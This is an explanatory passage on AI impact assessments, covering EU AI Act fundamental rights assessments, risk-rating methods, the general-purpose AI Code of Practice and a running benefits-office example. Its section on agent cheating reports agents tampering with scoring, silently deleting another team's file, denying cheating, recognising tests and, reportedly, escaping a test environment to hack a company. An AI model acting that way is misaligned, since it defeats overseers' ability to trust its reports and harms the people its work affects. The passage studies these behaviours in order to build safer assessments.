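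The office could argue that the hold is still necessary because paying first would protect the budget slightly less well. But the hold would probably fail the proportionality test, at least for households without savings, because 30 euros is very little compared with four weeks without income. The office could much more easily defend a narrower rule, such as withholding money only once a caseworker has found evidence that a document is false.

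In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague applied this test to the legislation behind SyRI, a similar Dutch system that combined government data to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but ruled against the legislation because it did not strike a fair balance with the right to private life. The state had disclosed so little about the risk model that nobody could check how it worked, and the court did not need to find that the model was inaccurate. The benefits office's system has a similar weakness, since it would give caseworkers a score without reasons.

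### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* (FRIA) before they first use certain high-risk systems, mostly those for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page, the duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

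The European Parliament wanted deployers of nearly all the systems in Annex III of the AI Act to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Under the narrower final text, a private employer that uses high-risk software to reject job applicants normally doesn't need a FRIA, though a city council that uses the same software does.

The benefits office is a public body, so it needs a FRIA if its model is high-risk. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The office would be unwise to rely on the argument that its model only chooses files and caseworkers decide about eligibility, because the model's score estimates whether a claim is wrong. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a decision, but not those that profile people.

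A FRIA has six required parts.

| Article 27 requires | What the benefits office could write |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The model lists a tenth of new applications, caseworkers can remove files, and the office runs a check on the rest |
| How long and how often it will be used | Every week, for an initial period of one year |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants and their families, especially tenants without savings, people with several short jobs, and people who have fled a violent partner |
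| The specific risks of harm to them, considering what the provider has disclosed | Missed rent, repeated checks on the same people, a former partner learning somebody's address |
| Human oversight, following the provider's instructions | Caseworkers read the file before they see the score, and a named official can suspend the list |
| What happens if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | The office releases the payment at once, refunds late fees, and names a person who can explain the selection |

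The office could complete all six parts without asking whether it should use the model at all. Article 27 doesn't mention necessity or proportionality, although the Charter requires the office to respect both. The article also doesn't require the office to consult applicants. Parliament's version included participation, a detailed mitigation plan and explicit attention to vulnerable groups. Mantelero thinks leaving these elements out makes the duty harder to comply with, because an assessment without them would not protect people's rights adequately.

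Mantelero also criticises the Act for not clearly requiring providers to share their own assessment of the effects on rights. The office could require this in its contract with the software company.

An office can reuse an earlier FRIA, or an assessment by the provider, in similar cases. This makes sense for two districts of the same city that use the same model, but less so for two cities if one pays during checks and the other withholds payment, because the same software then affects people's rights very differently. The office must also update the information when it considers that any of the six parts has changed. For example, if it started to list a fifth of applications instead of a tenth, the number of households affected would double even with the same model.

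Finally, the office must send the completed template to the *market surveillance authority*, the national body that supervises AI systems, but it does not have to wait for approval. Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, with a summary of the FRIA's findings, so the public will usually see some of the result. The Act sets no fine for breaches of Article 27, which leaves the penalty to national law.

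### How it complements a data protection impact assessment

The office must already carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under the GDPR, because it would profile people systematically and on a large scale.

| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data | Certain deployers of high-risk AI systems |
| When | Before data processing that is likely to create a high risk to people | Before the first use of a covered system |
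| Rights considered | In principle all, in practice mostly data protection | All fundamental rights |
| Necessity and proportionality | Explicitly required | Not mentioned |
| Views of affected people | Required where appropriate | Not required |
| Role of the authority | The organisation consults it beforehand if a high risk remains | The deployer notifies it of the results |

Mantelero argues that DPIAs in practice give little attention to rights other than data protection, and that describing every effect in terms of data protection hides the reasoning about those other rights. He therefore disagrees with those who argued during the negotiations on the AI Act that the DPIA made a FRIA superfluous. At the benefits office, a DPIA could show that the software company stores payslips securely and deletes them on time. But it could easily miss how a four-week wait affects a child, who has rights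 but may hardly appear in the data.

The original Article 27 said that a FRIA should "complement" a DPIA that already covered some of the same material. Since the 2026 amendment, a deployer may refer to the relevant parts of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. This should save the office from describing the same process twice. It may also encourage the office to copy its conclusions about data security and add very little about rent or equal treatment.

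The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments in 64 pages. It covers necessity and proportionality in the part on data protection, so a team may apply them only to the use of data. The benefits office should also assess whether the payment hold is necessary and proportionate, because the hold would raise the same problem even if the office kept all its records on paper.

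### The timetable in December 2026

Article 27 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties for the systems in Annex III, including those under Article 27, to 2 December 2027. The lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* confirms that deployers must comply from the new date.

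Systems already in use by then will fall under the Act only once somebody significantly changes their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the office starts using its model in November 2027, it could therefore argue that it doesn't need a FRIA for almost three years, whereas if it started a month later it would need one first. This gives public bodies an incentive to buy early, when they have the least guidance. The GDPR and the Charter apply in the meantime, so the office would still need a DPIA and a justification for interfering with people's rights.

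The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, has to provide a questionnaire for the assessment. It published a draft with explanatory guidance on 16 November 2026 and is collecting comments until 15 January 2027. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the draft, which follows the structure of Article 27. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool. The network of European human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), had asked for guidance and for meaningful public consultation on the questionnaire, though how meaningful the consultation is will depend on what the AI Office changes.

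Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, says that the 2026 amendments are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much, but people who want stronger protection could make a similar criticism of the changes to Article 27, because the amendment changed the date and simplified the paperwork but left the six required parts of the assessment as they were.

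### Mantelero's method

Article 27 contains no method for judging whether an effect on a right is serious. Mantelero has developed one, which the Catalan data protection authority (APDCAT) has adopted. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) adapts it for researchers who apply for EU funding.

The team first describes the system and its setting, and identifies the rights it may affect. For each right, the team then gives four ratings, each from low to very high:

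- *Probability* is how likely the harm to the right is.
- *Exposure* is how much of the affected population it could reach.
- *Gravity* is how seriously it would restrict people in exercising the right.
- *Effort* is how hard it would be for them to overcome the harm.

One table combines probability and exposure into likelihood, and another combines gravity and effort into severity. A third combines likelihood and severity into the risk to that right. The team then plans safeguards and repeats the ratings to find the *residual risk*, the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. Rijo (2026) points out in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the method uses words instead of points and never averages different rights.

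Suppose the benefits office rates three rights and then decides to pay applicants during the check.

| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Risk | Residual risk if the office pays during the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social assistance | High | High | High | Low |
| Equal treatment | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Privacy and data protection | Very high | Medium | High | High |

Paying applicants during the check does not protect their privacy, because caseworkers would still read the same bank statements. If the office averaged the last column, it would get "medium" and might conclude that it had dealt with the problem. Rating the rights separately makes it obvious that the office needs another safeguard, such as letting applicants black out purchases unrelated to the claim.

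A weakness of the exposure rating is that it depends on which group the affected people are compared with. If 1,000 applicants with flawless forms have to wait, they are only 5% of all applicants but 50% of the people on the list. A handful of people who have fled a violent partner would be a very small share of either group, although the harm to them could be catastrophic. The rating can therefore reintroduce the idea that a grave effect matters less when it falls on few people. The office can avoid this by assessing such a group separately and asking what share of that group the system could harm.

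Mantelero considers the assessment a task for experts that a questionnaire cannot fully automate. He recommends recording how reliable the evidence is and how far the experts agree. At the benefits office, this would help readers tell whether a "medium" rating for equal treatment was measured or was a guess by someone who had never seen the error rates for different groups.

### Can anyone score a right?

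Some lawyers object to rating risks to rights at all. *A Risk to a Right?* (Van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit, 2016) questions whether data protection law can sensibly combine risk management with legal judgments about rights. A court decides whether an authority has violated somebody's right after hearing both sides, whereas a risk assessor estimates what may happen before anyone has complained. A violation rated "medium" is still a violation, but an organisation might treat a reduction from "high" to "medium" as permission to go ahead, even though the interference remains unjustified.

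Mantelero argues that the Act requires some measurement of risk so that organisations can compare designs and account for their choice. A team can use the ratings to decide what to examine first and to check whether a safeguard has helped, but not to determine whether an interference with a right is lawful.

This is a good reply as long as teams use the ratings that way. But very different harms can get the same label, as in any risk matrix, and teams that use ratings to decide where to look first will pay less attention to whatever ranks last. The benefits office could therefore write out the legal test for every right it rates medium or higher, and give a reason for each "low" rating. It should never use a residual rating as its only argument for going ahead.

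### Two methods with different steps

The Dutch *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment* (2021), known by its Dutch abbreviation IAMA, relies less on ratings. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote it for the Dutch interior ministry. A team of people from different disciplines discusses why the organisation wants an algorithm, then the data and the algorithm itself, and then how staff will use the output. The last part is about fundamental rights and has seven steps. The team asks:

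1. Which fundamental rights does the algorithm affect?
2. Does specific legislation apply?
3. How serious is the interference?
4. What aims does the organisation pursue?
5. Is the algorithm an effective way to achieve them?
6. Is it necessary, or would a less intrusive measure do?
7. Do the aims justify the interference?

The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA in November 2024. It is a non-binding method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An organisation first analyses the system's context, which helps it decide whether a full assessment is worthwhile. It then plans how to involve affected people, assesses the risks and impacts, and draws up a mitigation plan. It judges each impact by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. In the mitigation plan, avoiding a harm takes priority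 over reducing it, and compensation comes last.

| | Mantelero | Dutch assessment | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The system, its setting and the rights it may affect | Why the organisation wants an algorithm | Whether the context calls for a full assessment |
| How it judges seriousness | Four ratings for each right | Discussion of how serious the interference is | Scale, scope, reversibility and probability |
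| Affected people | Depends on the organisation and context | Part of the discussion where the team invites them | A separate step |
| Final step | Safeguards and residual risk | Whether the aims justify the interference | Mitigation plan, with later reviews |

The Dutch assessment follows the legal test most closely, so it would probably best reveal the problem with the payment hold. At the sixth step, the office would have to explain why it can't pay first. But the people who want the model may also decide whether its aims justify the interference, and they can easily persuade themselves that they do. HUDERIA gives applicants a firmer place in the process, though a careless organisation could use the initial screening to skip the rest of the assessment. Mantelero's method makes it easiest to see whether a safeguard has worked.

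The office could combine the three assessments without completing each one. It could start with the Dutch assessment's question about why it wants software at all, invite applicants to take part as HUDERIA suggests, use Mantelero's ratings to compare safeguards, and finish with the Dutch assessment's last two steps.

### What happened when organisations tried them

Utrecht University's *IAMA in actie* (2024) draws lessons from 15 assessments at Dutch public bodies. This is a respectable number for such a new method, and it shows that ordinary public bodies can complete an assessment. However, the university was evaluating a method it had designed itself, and public bodies that take part in such a project are probably more careful than average.

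The Catalan method had a smaller trial. According to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026), the authority presented its model in January 2025 after assessing four real cases: student results and dropout, personnel management, cancer treatment based on medical images, and a voice assistant for older people. Mantelero led the working group, and his university concluded from the cases that organisations could do without long checklists. By late 2025, according to APDCAT, Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country were using the model as a reference.

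In October 2026, APDCAT released free software that takes an organisation through the method in six steps and produces a report. It runs on the organisation's own computer, so the benefits office could describe its model without sharing confidential details. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. If the office rates every harm as unlikely, the report will show low risks.

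Neither trial can show that a FRIA protects people better than a good DPIA would. To test that, researchers would need to assign separate teams to assess the same systems with each method, then compare the harms each team found, the hours it spent and the changes it made. An extra 40 hours on a FRIA would clearly be worthwhile if it led an office to end its payment hold, but probably not if it only added documentation.

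The Commission could collect such evidence. It invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test the draft template on one of their own systems. It could ask each volunteer to record what they would have done without the template, and check a year later which promised safeguards they had put in place.

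## Assessing general-purpose models and agents

In the Commission's draft template, the deployer first describes the process in which it will use the system. Failure mode analysis and Canada's questionnaire also depend on knowing what the software is for. A *general-purpose model* can do many tasks and has no single intended use. Its developer can't list the people it will affect, because one customer may use it to write advertisements and another to read payslips.

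Agents are difficult to assess even when their purpose is clear, because they choose their own steps. The benefits office could describe everything its scoring model does, but an agent asked to verify a lease might compare it with last year's, search the web for the landlord, or write to the other tenant named on it. If that tenant is a violent partner whom the applicant has fled, the letter could put her in danger.

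In practice, developers of the most capable models assess what a model could do no matter who uses it, and each deployer assesses its own use of the model.

### The EU's process for the most capable models

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning possible large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives these providers a voluntary way to comply. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's chairs said they wrote it with about 5 to 15 companies in mind and warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

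A provider that follows the Code first identifies risks. It must always consider four: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It adds others based on past incidents, similar models and warnings from the AI Office. For each risk, it then writes scenarios of how the model could lead to harm. These scenarios partly make up for the model's lack of a specific purpose, because they specify a user and a use that the provider can test.

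The provider then gathers evidence from research, forecasts and interviews, and tests the model's capabilities and tendencies. The tests must include open-ended exploration, since a fixed set of questions can't reveal behaviour nobody thought to test for. The provider uses the evidence and test results to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate may be a range of probabilities, but the Code also allows a word such as "moderate" or a cell in a risk matrix, so the ranking errors that Cox described can occur here too.

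Before deciding whether to release the model, the provider needs criteria for how much risk is acceptable. For the four mandatory risks, the criteria are measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The provider must also apply a safety margin. Suppose a provider sets a tier at completing 50% of a set of expert hacking exercises, and its new model completes 44%. If users of earlier models achieved up to ten percentage points more than the provider's own testers, the provider should treat 40% as the limit. The new model has then reached the tier and needs the corresponding safeguards.

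If the provider finds a risk unacceptable, it has to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Otherwise it may proceed, and it explains its decision in a report to the AI Office. The report contains the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the conditions under which the provider's justification would no longer hold. Stating these conditions is particularly useful because it commits the provider in advance to what would change its decision.

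CSET points out that providers choose their own acceptable level of risk but must set it beforehand, so that they can't relax it just before a release. This offers some protection, but a provider can still revise its framework between releases if it records the change and the reason. The AI Office also doesn't have to approve the model. It normally receives the report by the day of release, and a provider acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one.

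### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Several companies had similar policies before the Code existed. These policies can set a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards, or promises not to continue without them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared eight developers against the Code. It listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

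Companies base these thresholds on a model's abilities largely because they can test those before release, whereas harm also depends on who uses the model and how. But a threshold can be hard to measure even when it sounds precise. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has one for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic therefore has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without its own models, a rate nobody can observe.

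Companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. A company may have good reasons to reword a threshold that its tests can't measure, but outsiders should compare the old and new wording, especially if a model was close to the old threshold.

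### Estimating likelihood from a laboratory trial

A test of a model's abilities doesn't establish how likely harm is. For a biological weapon, an assessor would also need to know how many people might try to make one, whether they could get the materials, and how much the model would help them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured this last factor directly.

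In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the leading AI models of mid-2025 and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that screen requests and answers, so these can't explain the result.

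Despite this reassuring result, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on the core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 6.6% by the ends of that range gives a success rate with AI of between about 4.5% and 15.5%. An honest assessment would report the range, because "no significant difference" implies much more certainty than the trial supports.

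In the computer-based tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A developer that relied on such tests alone might overestimate how much its model helps novices in a laboratory, where they also need practical skills. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

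For a deployer, such as a company giving new laboratory staff an AI assistant, the trial suggests that a high score on a biology test is weak evidence that the assistant will help them. The trial does not imply that current models are safe without safeguards, because the models it tested are well out of date and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The benefits office can learn nothing about payslips from this trial, but it could copy the design by giving an agent to half of its caseworkers and comparing their checks with those of the other half.

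### How often agents cheat

An agent that can do a task may still take an improper shortcut. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

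The rates differ greatly. The figures for the two Claude models and the two worst performers come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
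| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The deployer's choice of model matters a great deal, and the developer's name is a poor predictor of how often a model cheats, since Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. But the benefits office can't assume that GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on 0.8% of its 2,000 checks, or 16 files a year, because the rate depends heavily on the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

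Instructions also affect how an agent behaves. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that strict instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though they increased it in four models. The office should therefore test an agent with the instructions it will actually use.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about more serious settings. Gray Swan's rates can't establish this because they come from ordinary tasks, but the worry is reasonable. InternetUA mentions that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked a real company, the AI firm Hugging Face, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

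Cheating also makes capability tests less reliable, as NIST has warned. In the study by Kouremetis, models passed an average of 41.5% of tasks under normal instructions but solved only 26.1% without cheating. An assessor who looked only at the pass rate would have overestimated the models' skill and missed the cheating.

### An outside check on a company's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and rates none of its four threat models above "low". The post also discloses a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the company's safety classifiers, which led Anthropic to revise an earlier rating.

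METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has checked several of Anthropic's assessments. Its access varied a great deal, as the notes to three of its publications show: METR (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1; Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*; and METR (2026), *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

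| Date in 2026 | Subject | What the reviewers could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and ten business days of testing | It could review and edit the summary |
| October | Risk that models act against their developer's intentions | Only the internal version of the risk report | It could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
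| November | Risk from AI that automates research | A private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data | It could redact non-public information, and the reviewers could disclose that it had |

In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not think AI had doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. Unlike Anthropic, METR found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

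METR reports its wider investigation in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main estimate, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. The uncertainty range, about 1.3 to 3 times, includes values on both sides of a doubling, which is why METR called it plausible instead of certain that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Anthropic stated in a securities filing the same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Based on the published findings, Cotra thinks the company has probably crossed it already.

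Readers can't check much of this. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is serious because faster competitors could increase the risk under review, but a company could also use it as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. The reviewers reduced this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

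Outside reviewers can also be harder to satisfy than the company itself. In an earlier review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. However, even a flawless risk report would be of limited use to the benefits office, because a model that poses no danger of catastrophe can still misread a lease.

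### Assessing one use of an agent

The office can define a specific purpose for a general-purpose model, which makes most of the earlier methods usable again. For example, an agent could compare payslips and leases with application forms and list any discrepancies, while a caseworker decides what to do about them. Defining the purpose narrowly also matters legally. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can become its provider, with much heavier duties than a deployer has.

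The office still can't list the agent's steps in advance, but it can list the tools it gives the agent and consider the worst use of each. An agent that can send email might contact a violent partner. If it can only draft letters, that could happen only if a caseworker sent a draft without reading it. Limiting an agent's tools reduces its autonomy whatever level the office has chosen, and it works even for steps nobody foresaw.

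It should then test the agent on old files with known answers, including some that the agent can finish only by cheating. If a payslip is missing, for example, the agent might copy the income from the form and report that the form and payslip agree. Caseworkers should check the agent's log for this rather than just ask the agent, because few models in the British tests admitted cheating.

If the agent handles 300 such files without inventing a figure, the true rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no invented figure in *n* files is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit of roughly 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 files. At that limit, the office could expect about two invented figures a year if 200 of its 2,000 yearly checks involve a missing payslip. The limit holds only if the test files resemble the real ones and the agent doesn't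 behave better because it recognises a test.

### When an update should reopen the assessment

A provider may replace the model behind an agent without any change that caseworkers can see. The European Commission lists examples of when a provider should update its report to the AI Office, and a deployer can adapt these examples.

| Reason for a provider to update its report | Equivalent at the benefits office |
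|---|---|
| A condition that would undermine the justification comes true | Caseworkers no longer read every file, although the assessment assumed that they would |
| The model's abilities, tendencies or tools change | A new version arrives, or the agent gains access to the land registry |
| Its use changes | Managers want it to review appeals as well |
| A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one | Another city finds that its agent invented payslip figures |
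| New evidence casts doubt on the tests | The old test files turn out to be much easier than current ones |

A provider that deliberately changes a model has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The office could apply the same rule through a contract that requires notice of new versions and lets it keep the old one until it has repeated its tests. An urgent security update is an exception, because delaying it could be more dangerous than installing it. In that case, the office could suspend the agent for a few days and let caseworkers run the checks.

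The office could repeat the tests without repeating everything, by running the new version on the same 300 files and comparing the results one by one. Suppose the old version made errors on 12 files and the new one makes errors on nine. The total has fallen, but the new version may have corrected 11 of the old errors and made eight new ones. If six of those eight concern tenants who share a flat, the office should reassess the effect on those tenants before it switches.

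### Can tests foresee a sudden gain in ability?

Critics object that a developer can only test for abilities it has thought of, using tasks it already has. A model might gain a dangerous ability between two tests, or show one only when given better tools. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its risk report, as well as the chance that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

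The tests are also becoming too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

One reply is that progress usually follows a trend, so assessors can learn something from the trend even when a test is uninformative. The June results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, and a small amount of further information from Anthropic supported this. METR used this evidence to judge that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But a trend is least useful when progress departs from it, which is the case critics worry about.

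The Code combines a safety margin with repeated testing. Providers run lighter tests at set points during development, can widen access in stages, and normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. The margin protects against a jump in capability only if it is larger than the jump, and nobody knows how large the next jump will be. Six months also brings more progress than it used to, equivalent to 8 to 18 months at the earlier pace if capabilities now advance 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It would make more sense to time full assessments by measured gains in capability than by the calendar.

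Neither reply fully answers the objection, so developers of the most capable models need safeguards that would still work if their forecasts were wrong. The benefits office has an easier task because it can restrict what the agent can access. It should enforce those restrictions in its payment and email systems, not only in the agent's instructions, because a more capable model may find a way around an instruction that the old model followed.

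## From a finished assessment to a decision

Even with good restrictions on its software, the benefits office still has to decide whether to use it. By this point the office has a list of harms, estimates of how serious they are, and a written justification for interfering with people's rights. It can use the software as planned, change it, limit it to some of the checks, or drop it. The assessment is useful only if it helps the office choose between these options.

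### Criteria fixed before the results arrive

Suppose the office tries the model for three months and pays applicants while it checks their applications. The software lists 500 of about 5,000 new applications. At present, 30% of checks find an error. Before the trial starts, the office writes down what it will do for each possible result.

| Result of the trial | Decision |
|---|---|
| At least 45% of listed files contain errors, and no group gets more than 1.25 times as many needless checks per 100 applicants as everyone else | Use the model for one year |
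| At least 45% contain errors, but one group exceeds that limit | Change the model and repeat the trial |
| Between 35% and 45% contain errors, and no group exceeds the limit | Use the model for half of the checks |
| Anything else | Drop the model |

The city council might reasonably prefer other numbers, but it should choose them before anyone has seen the results, because otherwise people can describe almost any result as promising. Suppose 33% of the listed files contain errors. Managers who have already paid for the software could call this an improvement on 30%. But with only 500 files, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the model may be no better than the current method.

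### Signature, review and publication

One named person with the power to stop the system should accept the residual risk. The project manager is a poor choice because her reputation may depend on the launch. The head of the benefits department could instead sign a specific statement, for example that the office expects to check 1,000 households a year whose forms are correct and will pay them while it checks them. If nobody signs, the software company can later say that the office chose to use the model, the managers can say that a committee approved it, and the committee can say that it only gave advice.

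An independent reviewer is most useful for finding mistakes the team would prefer not to notice, such as the contradictory answers in the Canadian unemployment assessment. The person who signs should receive the reviewer's comments unedited before signing, because a team that receives them first may summarise a serious objection as "minor concerns addressed".

When the office publishes its assessment, people outside can tell it things it doesn't know. A debt adviser who reads that the office expects "a few late fees" can reply that two of her clients lost their flats. The office should publish the criteria along with the assessment, since otherwise nobody outside would notice if it relaxed them after a disappointing trial.

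Approval also has to end at some point. The office should keep measuring the figures in its criteria and decide in advance which events reopen the decision. These might include a change in the rent rules, two months in a row in which under 40% of listed files contain errors, or an eviction after a needless check. Each event needs a default action, such as suspending the list until the head of department renews her approval in writing. Otherwise staff can discuss a warning for months while the software keeps listing people. The approval could also expire after a year, so that use of the software ends unless somebody decides to continue it.

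### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

Most of these elements appear in the rules for US federal agencies that the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), replaced an earlier one from the Biden administration. Its strictest rules cover *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a human reviews its output. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if agencies rely on it to decide benefit claims or detect fraud in public services, so the benefits office's list would probably qualify if the office were a federal agency.

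For each high-impact use, the agency has to:

- test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor performance and harmful effects
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

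The impact assessment compares the system's expected benefits with the existing process, and covers data quality, costs, and effects on privacy and civil rights. It must set a schedule for reassessment. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system looks for gaps, and the agency must pass any comments to the official who accepts the risk and signs the assessment.

This is a sensible design, but agencies do not have to set a minimum standard for approval beforehand, so an official could read a damning review and sign anyway. Agencies also don't have to publish the assessment, though they must publish a summary whenever they waive one of the practices or decide that a presumed high-impact use isn't high-impact. The public may therefore learn more about the exceptions than about the systems that followed every rule.

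Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they follow these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. But the agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power and must justify each waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days, and certify every year that it is still valid. These controls are fairly strong, but the same officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

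Pilots are exempt too, if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies should still follow the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. The memorandum does not define "limited", so the office's three-month trial might well count as a pilot, although 500 households would have to hand over their bank statements. It would be safer to complete the assessment before a trial on real applicants, then use the trial to correct the assessment.

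M-25-21 binds agencies but "does not create rights or obligations for the public". A person whose benefits an agency has cut could not enforce the memorandum herself, and a later administration could replace it as easily as the current one replaced the previous memorandum.

### South Korea, California and Colorado

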